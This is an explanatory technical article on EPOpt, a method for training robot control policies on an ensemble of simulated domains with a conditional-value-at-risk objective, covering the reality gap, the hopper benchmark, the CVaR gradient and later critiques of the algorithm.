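# Robust reinforcement learning from an ensemble of simulated domains

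## The gap between simulation and reality, and training on many simulated domains

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. For robots, most of this learning takes place in a simulator, and the resulting behaviour often fails on the real machine because every simulator is inaccurate in some way. One remedy is to train on an ensemble of simulated domains, which are versions of the simulator that differ in properties such as mass and friction, with the aim of finding a single controller that works in all of them. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) uses such an ensemble, but concentrates the training on the versions where the controller does worst and revises the mix of versions as data arrive from the system in which the controller has to work.

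The controller is the *policy*, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. Here it is usually a neural network with adjustable weights θ. One full run of the policy produces a *trajectory*, the record of states, actions and rewards. The sum of those rewards is the *return*. Many methods discount the sum by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Training adjusts θ to increase the expected return.

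One example is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with four body parts and three joints that moves in a vertical plane. It is a standard test problem and one of the two that Rajeswaran and colleagues used. The policy receives 12 numbers describing the robot's state and outputs three joint torques. At every step the reward is the forward velocity, plus a bonus of 1 for staying upright, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode ends when the hopper falls or after 1,000 steps. A return above 2,500 roughly means that the hopper moved forward for the whole episode without falling.

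### Why training happens in simulation, and what goes wrong

The most obvious reason to simulate is the number of attempts that training takes. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained their main hopper policies with 150 to 200 updates of 240 simulated episodes each, or 36,000 to 48,000 episodes in total. An untrained hopper soon falls over, and somebody would have to pick up a physical one each time. A half-trained policy can also be unstable, which endangers the robot and anyone near it. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) lists wear, and breakage while the robot tries out poor gaits, among the drawbacks of learning directly on hardware. Simulators have also become very fast. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, and *Physical AI*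 (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) cites work that trains walking policies for four-legged robots in minutes.

Simulation's drawback is the *reality gap*, the difference between simulated and real behaviour that makes a policy lose performance on transfer. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured it on a small four-legged robot whose gait depended on only two parameters. They optimised the gait in simulation for distance covered in ten seconds, then ran the best one on the real robot. Over ten repetitions, the best gaits averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm in reality, where results varied widely (standard deviation 425 mm). They attributed most of the loss to foot contact, because the simulator could not accurately reproduce how feet slip.

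The gaits had only two parameters, so they could map the whole space, with 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four peaks, while the real one apparently had a single important peak. Yet many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both. The simulator was accurate enough over part of the space, but the optimisation had moved outside that part, to gaits that scored highly because their physics was badly modelled. Optimising a neural network leaves far more room for this problem. The hopper policy has about 5,000 weights, and Rajeswaran and colleagues call deep networks "remarkably proficient at exploiting any systematic regularities in a simulator".

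Nor does the simulator have to be wrong in a systematic way for this to happen. Suppose the errors in its parameters average out to zero, so that the simulated score of any policy chosen in advance is right on average. Training does not choose the policy in advance. It picks the one with the highest simulated score, and that policy tends to be one that the errors happen to flatter. If Ĵₙ(θ) is the average return of policy θ over n randomly drawn versions of the simulator, then

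$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\hat J_n(\theta)\Big].$$

The left side is the expected training score, and the right side is the best average return that any single policy can actually achieve. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) derives the inequality from Jensen's inequality and calls the difference the simulation optimization bias. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, adds that the bias shrinks, in expectation, as n grows. This is a reason to train on many simulated versions even when robustness is not a goal. However, the guarantee applies to a target drawn from the same distribution as the training versions, and a real robot may not fit that distribution.

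A better simulator would help too, but it need not be the only way to improve transfer. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the difference between two environments from the difference in a given policy's return between them. A policy can transfer well from a visibly wrong simulator if its return does not depend on the parts that are wrong.

### A family of simulated domains

Rajeswaran and colleagues describe the many versions of a task as a family of Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness. The family is

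$$\mathcal{M}(p) = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}_p, \mathcal{R}_p, \gamma, S_{0,p}\rangle.$$

All members share the states 𝒮, the actions 𝒜 and the discount γ. The parameters p determine how states follow one another (𝒯ₚ), the reward (ℛₚ) and the distribution of starting states (S₀,ₚ). Each choice of p gives one *source domain*. The policy will finally run in the *target domain* 𝒲, which may be a real machine or, in many experiments, another simulation.

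For the hopper, p contains the mass of the torso, the friction of the ground, the damping of the foot joint and an inertia term for the joint. The designer doesn't know their exact values in the target, so he or she expresses a belief about them as a *source distribution* 𝒫. In the main hopper experiments, the torso mass had mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, within limits of 3 and 9, and the ground friction had mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.25, within limits of 1.5 and 2.5. Samples from 𝒫 form the ensemble. The policy never receives p as an input, so it must make both heavy and light robots hop with the same weights θ.

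Engineers measure what they can of p, but some properties are hard to measure precisely and others drift as parts wear. Measurements can also fail to separate the parameters. *Physical AI* notes that different combinations of motor strength, payload and control gain can produce almost the same motion. Some uncertainty usually remains after calibration, and the source distribution is used to represent it.

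### One simulator, the average, or the worst case

The expected return of policy θ in domain ℳ(p) is η(θ, p). The simplest approach is to maximise η(θ, p̂), where p̂ is the best single estimate of the parameters. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained three hopper policies this way, at torso masses of 3, 6 and 9, and tested each across a range of masses. None succeeded across the whole range. The policies were unstable at masses only slightly different from the ones they were trained on, and the hopper fell when it tried to move forward. Good performance at p̂ therefore gives very little information about performance at nearby parameter values.

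*Domain randomization* replaces the single estimate with an average over the source distribution:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[\eta(\theta,p)\big].$$

The program draws a new p, usually at the start of each episode, and trains with it. Muratore and colleagues trace the idea to the 1990s, when Nick Jakobi and co-workers added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and achieved what was arguably the first transfer of a learned controller from simulation to a real robot. Jakobi later argued that noise could hide the simulator's errors, but choosing the noise proved hard. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) describes one early experiment in which too much noise worked better than too little, and another in which very high noise did harm because controllers evolved to rely on it. Mouret and colleagues complain that Jakobi gave no general method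 for choosing what to make noisy and how. Recent methods mostly vary the simulator's physical parameters directly. According to *Physical AI*, legged robots now routinely walk using policies trained entirely in simulation, with randomized dynamics and learned models of their motors. Manipulation remains harder and typically needs some real data.

A high average return can hide failures. Suppose hopper policy A earns 3,400 on nine-tenths of the source distribution but only 600 on the heaviest tenth, where it falls, while policy B earns 3,000 everywhere. Domain randomization would select A because its average is 3,120, but A would fall if the real robot were heavy. The average also depends on how the designer drew the distribution. A range that contains the true value helps little if almost no samples land near it. Widening the range may make a policy cautious even on the nominal robot, because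 the policy must be safe under widely different dynamics. Lee (2026) describes this as a trade of precision for robustness in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*.

Robust control, the branch of control theory that designs controllers for uncertain systems, deals with hidden failures by looking only at the worst case. Its *max-min objective* takes a set U of possible parameters and solves

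$$\max_\theta\; \min_{p\in U}\; \eta(\theta,p).$$

Of the two imaginary policies, the max-min objective picks B, whose worst return is 3,000 against A's 600. But if the set also includes a hopper on ground so slippery that A and B both fall early and earn 300, the objective prefers a third policy, C, which barely moves. C collects the bonus of 1 per step for staying upright and earns about 1,000 on every hopper, including the slippery one. One far-fetched domain has produced a robot that stands still, and the objective cannot discount that domain because it uses no probabilities. If the set includes a domain in which no policy can do anything, every policy has the same worst case and the objective no longer guides the training. Muratore and colleagues make a similar point about training against an adversary that disturbs the robot. They note that an unrestricted adversary can always create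 situations in which the policy cannot win, so somebody has to set its strength, and the result is sensitive to that setting.

The average return gives too little weight to rare failures, and the max-min objective gives them too much. Rajeswaran and colleagues chose a compromise, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst fraction ε of cases.

### The EPOpt loop and where it comes from

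EPOpt, short for Ensemble Policy Optimization, alternates between two phases. In the first, it trains a policy in simulation to do well across the current source distribution, with emphasis on the domains where the policy does worst. It then runs this policy in the target domain for one episode and records the trajectory. In the second phase, it uses the trajectory to update the source distribution by Bayes' rule, raising the probability of parameter values under which the observed motion was likely. The cycle then repeats with the revised distribution. If the real hopper is heavier than expected, its motion should shift the distribution towards heavy hoppers, and later policies train mostly on those. Robustness also matters because the policy must first run on a system about which little is known. Its *direct transfer*, meaning its performance in the target before any training there, therefore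 determines how safely the data can be collected. In the paper, every target was another simulation.

Rajeswaran and colleagues trace the parts of EPOpt to two traditions. The concern with bad cases comes from robust control, where most results covered linear systems or decision processes with finitely many states, which are too simple to describe a robot that makes and breaks contact with the ground. The revision of the source distribution comes from model-based Bayesian reinforcement learning, which maintains a belief over possible models and narrows it through interaction. In its full form, that approach treats the unknown parameters as hidden parts of the state and computes a policy that acts to gain information when doing so is useful. A hopper might take a test hop to gauge its own weight, for example. Computing such a policy is very hard for continuous control problems of this size,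 so EPOpt instead trains its policy only for return, and whatever a trajectory reveals about mass or friction is a by-product. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, the source of the CVaR objective, had already offered a way to combine the two traditions, since it accepts a prior belief over models and still guards against bad outcomes, but few had tried it on problems with many continuous dimensions.

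Others had trained on ensembles before EPOpt. In 2010, Jack Wang and co-workers optimised simulated walking controllers for average performance under uncertainty. In 2015, Igor Mordatch and co-workers planned motions for a small humanoid over a finite set of models and ran them on the physical robot. Unlike these methods, EPOpt samples from a continuous distribution, trains a general neural network, and combines an emphasis on hard cases with updates to the distribution.

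### Two kinds of unmodeled effect

Rajeswaran and colleagues also claim robustness to *unmodeled effects*, which are features of the target that the source domains do not capture. The phrase covers two situations, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

An **unvaried parameter** is a quantity that the simulator contains but that the designer held fixed. In the EPOpt experiment on unmodeled effects, every source hopper had a torso mass of exactly 6, while friction, damping and joint inertia varied. The target hoppers had other masses. Some setting of the simulator reproduces the target exactly, but the source distribution gives that setting zero probability. The remedy is to add the mass to p and vary it.

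A **missing mechanism** is a process that the simulator leaves out or models with the wrong equations, so that no parameter setting reproduces the target. Delay is a common example. Lee explains that many simulators advance their physics only after the policy has returned an action, so the simulated robot does not move while the network computes. A real robot keeps moving, and the command that reaches its motors is based on a measurement that is already out of date. Contact is another example. MuJoCo, the physics simulator used in the EPOpt experiments, treats contacts as slightly soft, and *Physical AI* notes that a soft contact model can let a part slide into a tight fitting where the real part would jam. Changing the friction coefficient does not change the contact law. Physics engines also differ from one another in such mechanisms, so researchers can train in one engine and test in another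 as an easier substitute for testing in reality. Muratore and colleagues report notable differences when a policy moves between the engines Vortex and Bullet, even for rigid bodies, and name friction and contact models among the typical causes.

Adding an adjustable delay to the simulator turns a missing mechanism into a parameter that the source distribution can vary. Wear is hard to classify because a worn joint may at first look like a joint with different damping, then develop play that no damping value imitates. The distinction still matters because it determines which errors data from the target can correct. Enough informative trajectories can correct a wrong mass. But if the simulator lacks a delay that the target has, the same procedure can only find the masses and frictions that best imitate the delay, and the imitation may fail when the robot moves at a different speed.

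## The objective: do well on the worst fraction of domains

A policy's CVaR is its average return over the worst fraction ε of the source distribution, with domains ranked by the policy's expected return in each. For the hopper with ε = 0.1, it is the average return on the tenth of hoppers that the policy handles worst. Training adjusts θ to raise the CVaR, and the set of worst hoppers changes as θ does. For example, once the policy performs well on hoppers with heavy torsos, its worst tenth may consist of hoppers on slippery ground.

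In symbols, Rajeswaran and colleagues solve

$$\max_{\theta,\,y}\; \int_{\mathcal{F}(\theta)} \eta(\theta,p)\,\mathcal{P}(p)\,dp \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \mathbb{P}\big(\eta(\theta,P)\le y\big)=\epsilon .$$

Here P is a random draw from the source distribution, y is a cut-off return, and 𝓕(θ) is the set of parameters p for which η(θ, p) ≤ y. The constraint sets y so that exactly a fraction ε of the distribution has a return at or below it. θ and ε therefore determine y, even though it appears under the "max". The integral adds up the returns of the domains in 𝓕(θ), weighted by their probability. Dividing it by ε gives the average return over those domains, which is the CVaR. Since ε is a constant, the division does not change which policy is best.

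The constraint assumes that such a cut-off exists. With only a few domains, or with many that give the same return, there may be none. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, use a definition that works in either case:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\epsilon(\theta)=\frac{1}{\epsilon}\int_0^{\epsilon}\mathrm{VaR}_u(\theta)\,du .$$

VaRᵤ, the value at risk, is the return at the u-quantile, so VaR₀.₁ is the return that separates the worst tenth of domains from the rest. Averaging the quantiles from 0 to ε counts only part of a domain if including all of it would exceed the fraction ε.

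### Five domains, two policies

Suppose the source distribution consists of five equally likely domains. Policy A returns 100 in four of them and 0 in the fifth. Policy B returns 70 in all five. B's CVaR is 70 whatever ε is. For A, the worst fraction ε always includes the failed domain, which has probability 0.2, and the remaining ε − 0.2 comes from domains that return 100. For ε of at least 0.2, this gives

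$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\epsilon(A)=\frac{0.2\cdot 0+(\epsilon-0.2)\cdot 100}{\epsilon}=100-\frac{20}{\epsilon}.$$

Below 0.2 the worst fraction lies entirely inside the failed domain, and A scores 0.

| ε | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 | A |
| 0.8 | 75 | 70 | A |
| 2/3 | 70 | 70 | tie |
| 0.4 | 50 | 70 | B |
| 0.2 or less | 0 | 70 | B |

When ε = 1, the worst fraction is the whole distribution, so CVaR is the plain average and EPOpt has the same objective as domain randomization. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) argues for averaging in linear systems because it can give less conservative controllers than a worst-case objective and still keep the system stable with high probability. As ε shrinks towards 0, CVaR approaches the return in the worst domain, and EPOpt's objective approaches max-min. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore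 describe ε as setting the "level of relaxation from max-min objective".

The limit is the worst case among domains to which the source distribution gives some probability, so it depends on the distribution's bounds. In *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, a 2012 forerunner of EPOpt, Chen and Bowling point out that a worst-case analysis makes no sense without such bounds. For example, an untruncated normal distribution for torso mass would include hoppers with absurd weights. The hopper experiments exclude these by limiting torso mass.

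Between the two ends, CVaR takes account of how likely a bad domain is. On the slippery ground described earlier, a good hopping policy earned 300 instead of its usual 3,000, so it scored worse under the max-min objective than a policy that stood almost still and earned 1,000. If that ground has a probability of 0.001, the hopping policy's CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 2,973, and standing still scores higher only when ε is below about 0.00135. *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2019) adopts CVaR for the same reason.

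CVaR accounts for how badly a policy does in its worst domains, which surely matters for a robot that might break itself. Maximising the cut-off itself, the return the policy exceeds in all but a fraction ε of domains, seems simpler but ignores how low the returns below it are. In the example with ε = 0.4, A's cut-off is 100 and B's is 70, so A is better under this percentile objective. A would still be better if the failed domain returned −500, although its CVaR would drop from 50 to −200.

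CVaR ignores differences in return above the cut-off. At ε = 0.2, policy B ties with a policy that returns 70 in one domain and 100 in the other four, although the other policy is clearly better. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, remove the tie by maximising a weighted sum of the average and the CVaR. Hiraoka and colleagues instead maximise average performance and require the CVaR to stay above a chosen level. EPOpt uses CVaR alone, so its performance on easy domains is a side effect of training on hard ones.

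None of these objectives is easy to optimise exactly. Lobo and colleagues show that finding the best policy for theirs is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. This holds even when the objective is the plain average over models, so the difficulty does not come from the emphasis on bad cases. EPOpt instead improves a neural network step by step, with no guarantee of reaching the best policy.

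### An adversary who reweights the domains

CVaR has a second definition, known as its dual form, which explains what kind of robustness it buys. Imagine an adversary who may change the probabilities of the source domains after seeing the policy. If domain i has source probability wᵢ and the adversary replaces it with qᵢ, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\epsilon(\theta)=\min_{q}\;\sum_i q_i\,\eta(\theta,p_i)\qquad\text{where}\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{w_i}{\epsilon},\quad \sum_i q_i=1 .$$

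The adversary can multiply each domain's probability by any factor from 0 to 1/ε, as long as the new probabilities add up to 1. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) states this for costs, and *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) states it for rewards. The two definitions agree because the adversary does best by giving the worst domain as much weight as the limit allows, then the next worst, and so on until the weights add up to 1. Each of these weights is 1/ε times the original probability, so together they cover exactly a fraction ε of the source distribution, which is the fraction over which the first definition averages.

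In the example, at ε = 0.4 the adversary can multiply a domain's weight by up to 2.5. It can raise the failed domain's weight from 0.2 to 0.5, and the other half goes to domains where A returns 100, so A scores 50, as before. At ε = 2/3 the adversary can raise the failed domain's weight only to 0.3, so A scores 0.7 × 100 = 70, which is the tie in the table. At ε = 1 the adversary can't change the weights.

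So a policy with a CVaR of c has an average return of at least c under every reweighting within the limit. This protects against a source distribution with the wrong proportions, provided that the source domains are right and the CVaR is exact rather than estimated from a few samples. For example, if the designer of the hopper experiment put too little probability on heavy torsos, the policy's average return under the correct probabilities is still at least c, as long as those probabilities are within the limit.

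The guarantee can fail to cover a batch of robots even when they all lie inside the range used for training. If torso mass follows the stated normal distribution, cut off at 3 and 9, masses between 8 and 9 have a probability of about 7%. For a batch of robots that all lie between 8 and 9, that probability has to rise to 1, a factor of about 14. The guarantee at ε = 0.1 allows a factor of only 10, so it doesn't cover this batch. Lowering ε to 0.05 raises the limit to 20, which is enough.

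The guarantee concerns averages, so it does not bound the return on a single robot. Policy A, for example, has a CVaR of 50 at ε = 0.4 but returns 0 in one domain. For a single target, CVaR supports only a statement about probability. The cut-off is never lower than the average of the returns below it, so a policy with a CVaR of c returns at least c in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the source distribution. With ε = 0.1, the policy has at least a 90% chance of returning c or more on the target, but only if the target is drawn at random from the source distribution.

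The objective guarantees nothing outside the source domains. The adversary can raise each domain's weight only up to a fixed multiple of its original weight, so a domain with zero weight stays at zero. If every source hopper has a torso mass of exactly 6, the adversary can't produce a hopper of mass 7, however small ε is, or add a delay that the simulator lacks. Lee makes a similar point about domain randomization, which can help when the real system falls within or near the training variations but carries no guarantee for arbitrary conditions. A policy trained with EPOpt may well cope with an unmodeled effect, but we would need experiments to show it.

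### What a choice of ε commits the designer to

Because ε is a fraction of the source distribution, its meaning depends on that distribution. Suppose the designer gives the domain where A fails a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.2. A's CVaR becomes 100 − 5/ε, and B is better only when ε is below 1/6. At ε = 0.4, the better policy is now A instead of B, although the policies and the five domains are the same. Calling a policy "robust at ε = 0.1" therefore means little unless the source distribution is also given.

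Hopeless domains, which can leave the max-min objective unable to distinguish between policies, also put a lower limit on ε. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who will die under any treatment. CVaR avoids the problem only if ε is larger than the probability of such cases. If no return is negative and one of five equally likely domains returns 0 under every policy, then every policy has a CVaR of 0 at ε = 0.2, and training cannot improve it. At ε = 0.4, half of the worst fraction comes from domains where the policy can still improve. A designer who widens the source distribution to be safe may fill the worst tenth with robots that no policy could control.

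### Ranking domains and ranking trajectories

The objective ranks domains by expected return, but the EPOpt algorithm never computes expected returns. In each iteration, it draws N sets of parameters, runs a single episode with each, ranks the N trajectories by their returns, and trains on the worst fraction ε. A trajectory's return may be low because the domain is hard, or because of an awkward starting position or the random variation the policy adds to its actions to explore.

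Suppose there are two equally likely domains. Domain 1 always returns 50. Domain 2 returns 0 or 120 with equal chance, for an average of 60. With ε = 0.25, the objective depends only on domain 1, which has the lower average, so the CVaR over domains is 50. But the worst quarter of trajectories consists entirely of the zeros from domain 2, so the CVaR over trajectories is 0. The algorithm therefore trains only on domain 2, although the objective was supposed to improve domain 1.

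A result by Chow and colleagues clarifies what the algorithm optimises instead. They show that the CVaR of a trajectory's total cost equals its expected cost when an adversary may alter the transition probabilities at every step, provided the product of the changes along any trajectory is at most 1/ε. This limit covers the whole episode, so the adversary cannot make the worst happen every time. The result applies to EPOpt if drawing the domain counts as the first step. With ε = 0.25, the limit is a factor of 4. In the example, the adversary uses a factor of 2 to make domain 2 certain and another factor of 2 to make its zero certain. If the adversary could reweight only the domains, the lowest value it could reach would be the 50 from domain 1.

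This adversary can do everything the other one can and more, so the CVaR over trajectories is never higher than the CVaR over domains. The algorithm therefore optimizes a pessimistic version of the stated objective. That is reassuring for safety, but the pessimism also covers bad luck within a domain. If luck affects returns more than the domain does, most of the training may go toward unlucky trajectories rather than hard domains.

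Chow and colleagues also proposed an algorithm to find the best policy for this kind of CVaR, but Hau and colleagues later showed with a small counterexample that it doesn't always find it. The adversary should choose the weights after seeing the whole policy, but the algorithm in effect lets the policy respond to the weights, so it can overestimate the achievable value. The equivalence still holds for a fixed policy, and EPOpt is unaffected because it uses a different method.

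Rajeswaran and colleagues cite *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) for the theory behind that method. Its analysis concerns a single random payoff, such as the return of one trajectory, so it fits the algorithm better than it fits the stated objective. The payoff must be bounded and vary continuously, and some smoothness conditions must hold. Under these conditions, and with a correction term that EPOpt replaces with a different one, the error of the estimated gradient shrinks on average in proportion to 1/√N, and training converges to a local optimum. Tamar and colleagues warn that the estimates become very noisy when ε is close to 0, since only about εN samples count.

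A finite sample also makes the CVaR itself look too good. Chen and Bowling's method draws N domains and scores the policy on the k where its expected return is lowest. This score approaches the CVaR at ε = k/N as N grows, but the difference is large for small N. Policy A has a CVaR of 0 at ε = 0.2, but five random draws miss the failed domain with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so A's average score on the worst one of five is 33. With 240 draws, its average score on the worst 48 is about 5.

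Chen and Bowling rank domains by expected return, as EPOpt's objective requires. Greenberg and colleagues do the same in meta-learning, where a policy adapts to each new task as it gathers experience there. They run several episodes per task, average the returns, and train on every episode, successful or not, from the tasks with the lowest averages. A trajectory in which a heavy hopper stays upright is useful evidence of how to control a heavy hopper, and ranking by trajectory would probably discard it. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) make the general point that returns vary with both the conditions and the agent's actions, and that training should seek out bad conditions without overlooking good actions.

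Averaging takes many episodes, though. In the two-domain example, a single episode from domain 2 falls below 50 half of the time, which makes domain 2 look like the harder domain. The chance of this is still 31% when averaging over four episodes and 23% when averaging over sixteen. EPOpt would use those sixteen episodes to sample sixteen different domains instead of one.

Ranking by trajectory instead of by domain can change which policy is best. Suppose that going left returns 100 in one domain and 0 in another, that going right does the reverse, and that the policy cannot tell the two equally likely domains apart. Always going left has a CVaR over domains of 0 at ε = 0.5. Tossing a coin gives an expected return of 50 in both domains, and so a CVaR of 50. Lobo and colleagues note that the best policy for their objective, which also ranks models by expected return, may have to be random.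 The coin toss gains nothing when the ranking is by trajectory, because half of all episodes still return 0. An average of 50 may be a real improvement for a company that runs thousands of robots, but the owner of one robot that gets a single attempt might prefer to rank by trajectory, as the algorithm does.

How much the mismatch matters for the hopper depends on how much returns vary within a single domain. For the finished policy at ε = 0.1, Rajeswaran and colleagues report that the 10th percentile of returns in a given domain is nearly equal to the average, so the two rankings should mostly agree. That measurement doesn't cover the earlier stages of training, when the policy still performs poorly and a fall may be due as much to chance as to a heavy torso.

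## The EPOpt algorithm and the cost of discarding trajectories

EPOpt trains on the worst fraction ε of a batch of trajectories. With ε = 0.1 and the batch size that Rajeswaran and colleagues used, one iteration runs as follows:

1. Draw N = 240 parameter settings from the source distribution.
2. Run the current policy for one episode, of at most 1,000 steps, in each of the 240 simulators.
3. Compute the discounted return of each trajectory and find the cut-off Q, the ε-percentile of the 240 returns. Here Q is the 24th lowest.
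4. Keep the 24 trajectories with returns at or below Q and discard the other 216.
5. Use the 24 to take one policy-gradient step, which changes the weights θ.

The next iteration starts with 240 new draws. Because the ranking uses discounted returns, late falls have little effect on it. If γ were 0.99, the reward at step 500 would be discounted to less than 1% of its original value, and a hopper that fell at that step would rank almost as high as one that never fell.

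Any batch policy-gradient method can carry out the last step. Rajeswaran and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far one update may move the policy. They measured the change in action probabilities by Kullback–Leibler divergence and limited it to 0.01 per update. REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method, has no such limit and did significantly worse in a comparison at ε = 1. The policy network had two hidden layers of 64 tanh units each. It outputs the means of the normal distributions from which actions are drawn, and training also adjusts the standard deviations.

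### The gradient of a tail average

Let f(z; θ) be the probability density of a trajectory's return z, and let ν be the ε-quantile of the returns. The CVaR over trajectories is then

$$\Phi(\theta)=\frac1\epsilon\int_{-\infty}^{\nu} z\,f(z;\theta)\,dz\qquad\text{where}\qquad \int_{-\infty}^{\nu} f(z;\theta)\,dz=\epsilon .$$

A change in θ alters the density and also moves ν. Tamar and colleagues differentiate both expressions with respect to θ. The second integral is constant, so its derivative is zero:

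$$0=\int_{-\infty}^{\nu}\nabla f\,dz+f(\nu)\,\nabla\nu,\qquad \nabla\Phi=\frac1\epsilon\Big[\int_{-\infty}^{\nu} z\,\nabla f\,dz+\nu f(\nu)\,\nabla\nu\Big].$$

Substituting the first equation into the second removes the unknown ∇ν. Since ∇f = f ∇log f, the result is an average over the worst fraction:

$$\nabla\Phi=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\nu)\,\nabla\log f(R;\theta)\;\big|\;R\le\nu\big].$$

Nobody knows the density of a hopper's returns, but an equivalent formula holds with the probability of the whole trajectory in place of f. The physics and the source distribution do not depend on θ, so only the policy's own action probabilities π_θ(a|s) remain. With Q as the estimate of ν, the gradient estimate is

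$$\hat g=\frac{1}{\epsilon N}\sum_{k:\,R_k\le Q}(R_k-Q)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_{k,t}\mid s_{k,t}).$$

Every factor R_k − Q is zero or negative, so the update only makes actions in the retained trajectories less likely, strongly for the worst trajectories and hardly at all for those near the cut-off. Good behaviour becomes more likely only indirectly, as probability shifts away from bad behaviour.

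The subtracted ν is called a baseline. An ordinary policy gradient can use any constant as its baseline, because the average of ∇log f over all trajectories is zero. The average over only the worst tenth is generally not zero, because a change of policy can move trajectories into or out of that tenth. The choice of constant therefore affects the gradient, and only ν makes it correct.

Tamar and colleagues illustrate this with returns that follow a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, at ε = 0.5. Raising θ raises every return equally, so the true gradient is 1. Without a baseline, the formula gives about 1 − 0.8θ, which is −7 at θ = 10. (They print a plus sign, apparently by mistake, but the error is just as large.) The hopper's returns are also mostly positive, so an update without a baseline would make a fall that earned 400 more likely, simply because 400 is positive.

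EPOpt's baseline is an estimate of the return still to come, rather than Q. The estimate is a linear function of features that vary over time, fitted only to the kept trajectories. The simplest baseline of this kind is a constant, the average return of the kept trajectories. In the normal example, it gives a gradient of 0.36 whatever θ is, which has the right sign but is too small because it leaves out the credit for lifting trajectories out of the worst fraction. It still makes the better of the bad trajectories more likely, such as one in which the hopper manages six hops before it falls instead of two. Greenberg and colleagues note that methods like EPOpt often accept extra bias in exchange for less noise, so the convergence guarantee of Tamar and colleagues may not apply.

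The special baseline comes from ranking trajectories. If EPOpt ranked domains by expected return, as its stated objective does, the gradient would be the average of the ordinary gradients in the worst domains. This formula, which contains no ν, goes back to Hong and Liu in 2009 and appears in *Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020). *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) builds a policy gradient on it, which requires estimating the policy's value in every sampled environment.

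To test the effect of the baseline, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained for 100 iterations at ε = 1 with it, then for another 100 at ε = 0.1 either with or without it. Without it, the average return over the source distribution dropped very quickly. The same happened when they also omitted the baseline from the first 100 iterations.

So EPOpt needs some baseline, but the test does not isolate the bias that Tamar and colleagues describe. Leaving out the baseline also hurt learning at ε = 1, where doing so adds only noise, and noise does more damage with 24 trajectories than with 240. A run with Q itself as the baseline would have been more informative.

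### Why training starts at ε = 1

Rajeswaran and colleagues found that learning was unstable when they used a small ε from the first iteration. An untrained hopper falls in almost every domain, so the worst tenth of its episodes contains only the quickest falls. The updates then mostly penalise those falls, and the few episodes with a promising hop are among the 216 that the algorithm discards. The researchers think this limits the exploration that finds good trajectories.

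To remedy this, they begin with ε = 1, which trains on the whole batch, and switch to the smaller value later. When they compared values of ε, they used ε = 1 for the first 100 of 200 iterations. In the ε = 0.1 case, they simulated 24,000 episodes over the remaining 100 iterations and trained on 2,400 of them. Tamar and colleagues had also started from a partly trained policy when they optimised the CVaR of Tetris scores.

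### What the discarded trajectories contained

Later work identified two defects in this scheme. The first is that it wastes data. Greenberg and colleagues prove that drawing trajectories directly from the worst fraction ε, instead of filtering them out of a full batch, would cut the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of at least 1/ε, provided the cut-off is accurate. At ε = 0.1, that is a factor of at least ten. For the hopper, the scheme may discard an even larger share of time steps than of trajectories, because the poor trajectories it keeps can be short ones in which the robot fell early.

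Smaller values of ε make this worse. In one Tetris experiment, Tamar and colleagues used ε = 0.01 with 200 games per update, so only about two games contributed to each update. They then altered the game's random transitions and reweighted the results to correct for the change. With this technique, called importance sampling, training converged more than twice as fast.

Greenberg and colleagues call the other defect "blindness to success". If a good strategy appears by chance during exploration, its episodes have high returns, so they never enter the update.

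Their demonstration uses the Guarded Maze, an 8 × 8 maze with a target worth 16 points. Each step loses the agent one point, up to a total of 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The agent can't tell in advance whether the guard is there. The expected loss to the guard is 6.4 points, less than the detour loses in extra steps, so the short path is better on average, but the long path has the better CVaR at ε = 0.05.

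Greenberg and colleagues trained an agent in this maze using the gradient of Tamar and colleagues. At the start, about 10% of its episodes reached the target by the long path. As training discouraged the short path, that share rose to as much as 50% around the 15th update. None of these episodes was ever in the worst 5%. After about ten updates, the worst 5% of most batches were all episodes that avoided the guard but never found the target, each with a return of −32. In those batches, every kept return equalled the cut-off, so every factor R_k − Q was zero and so was the gradient.

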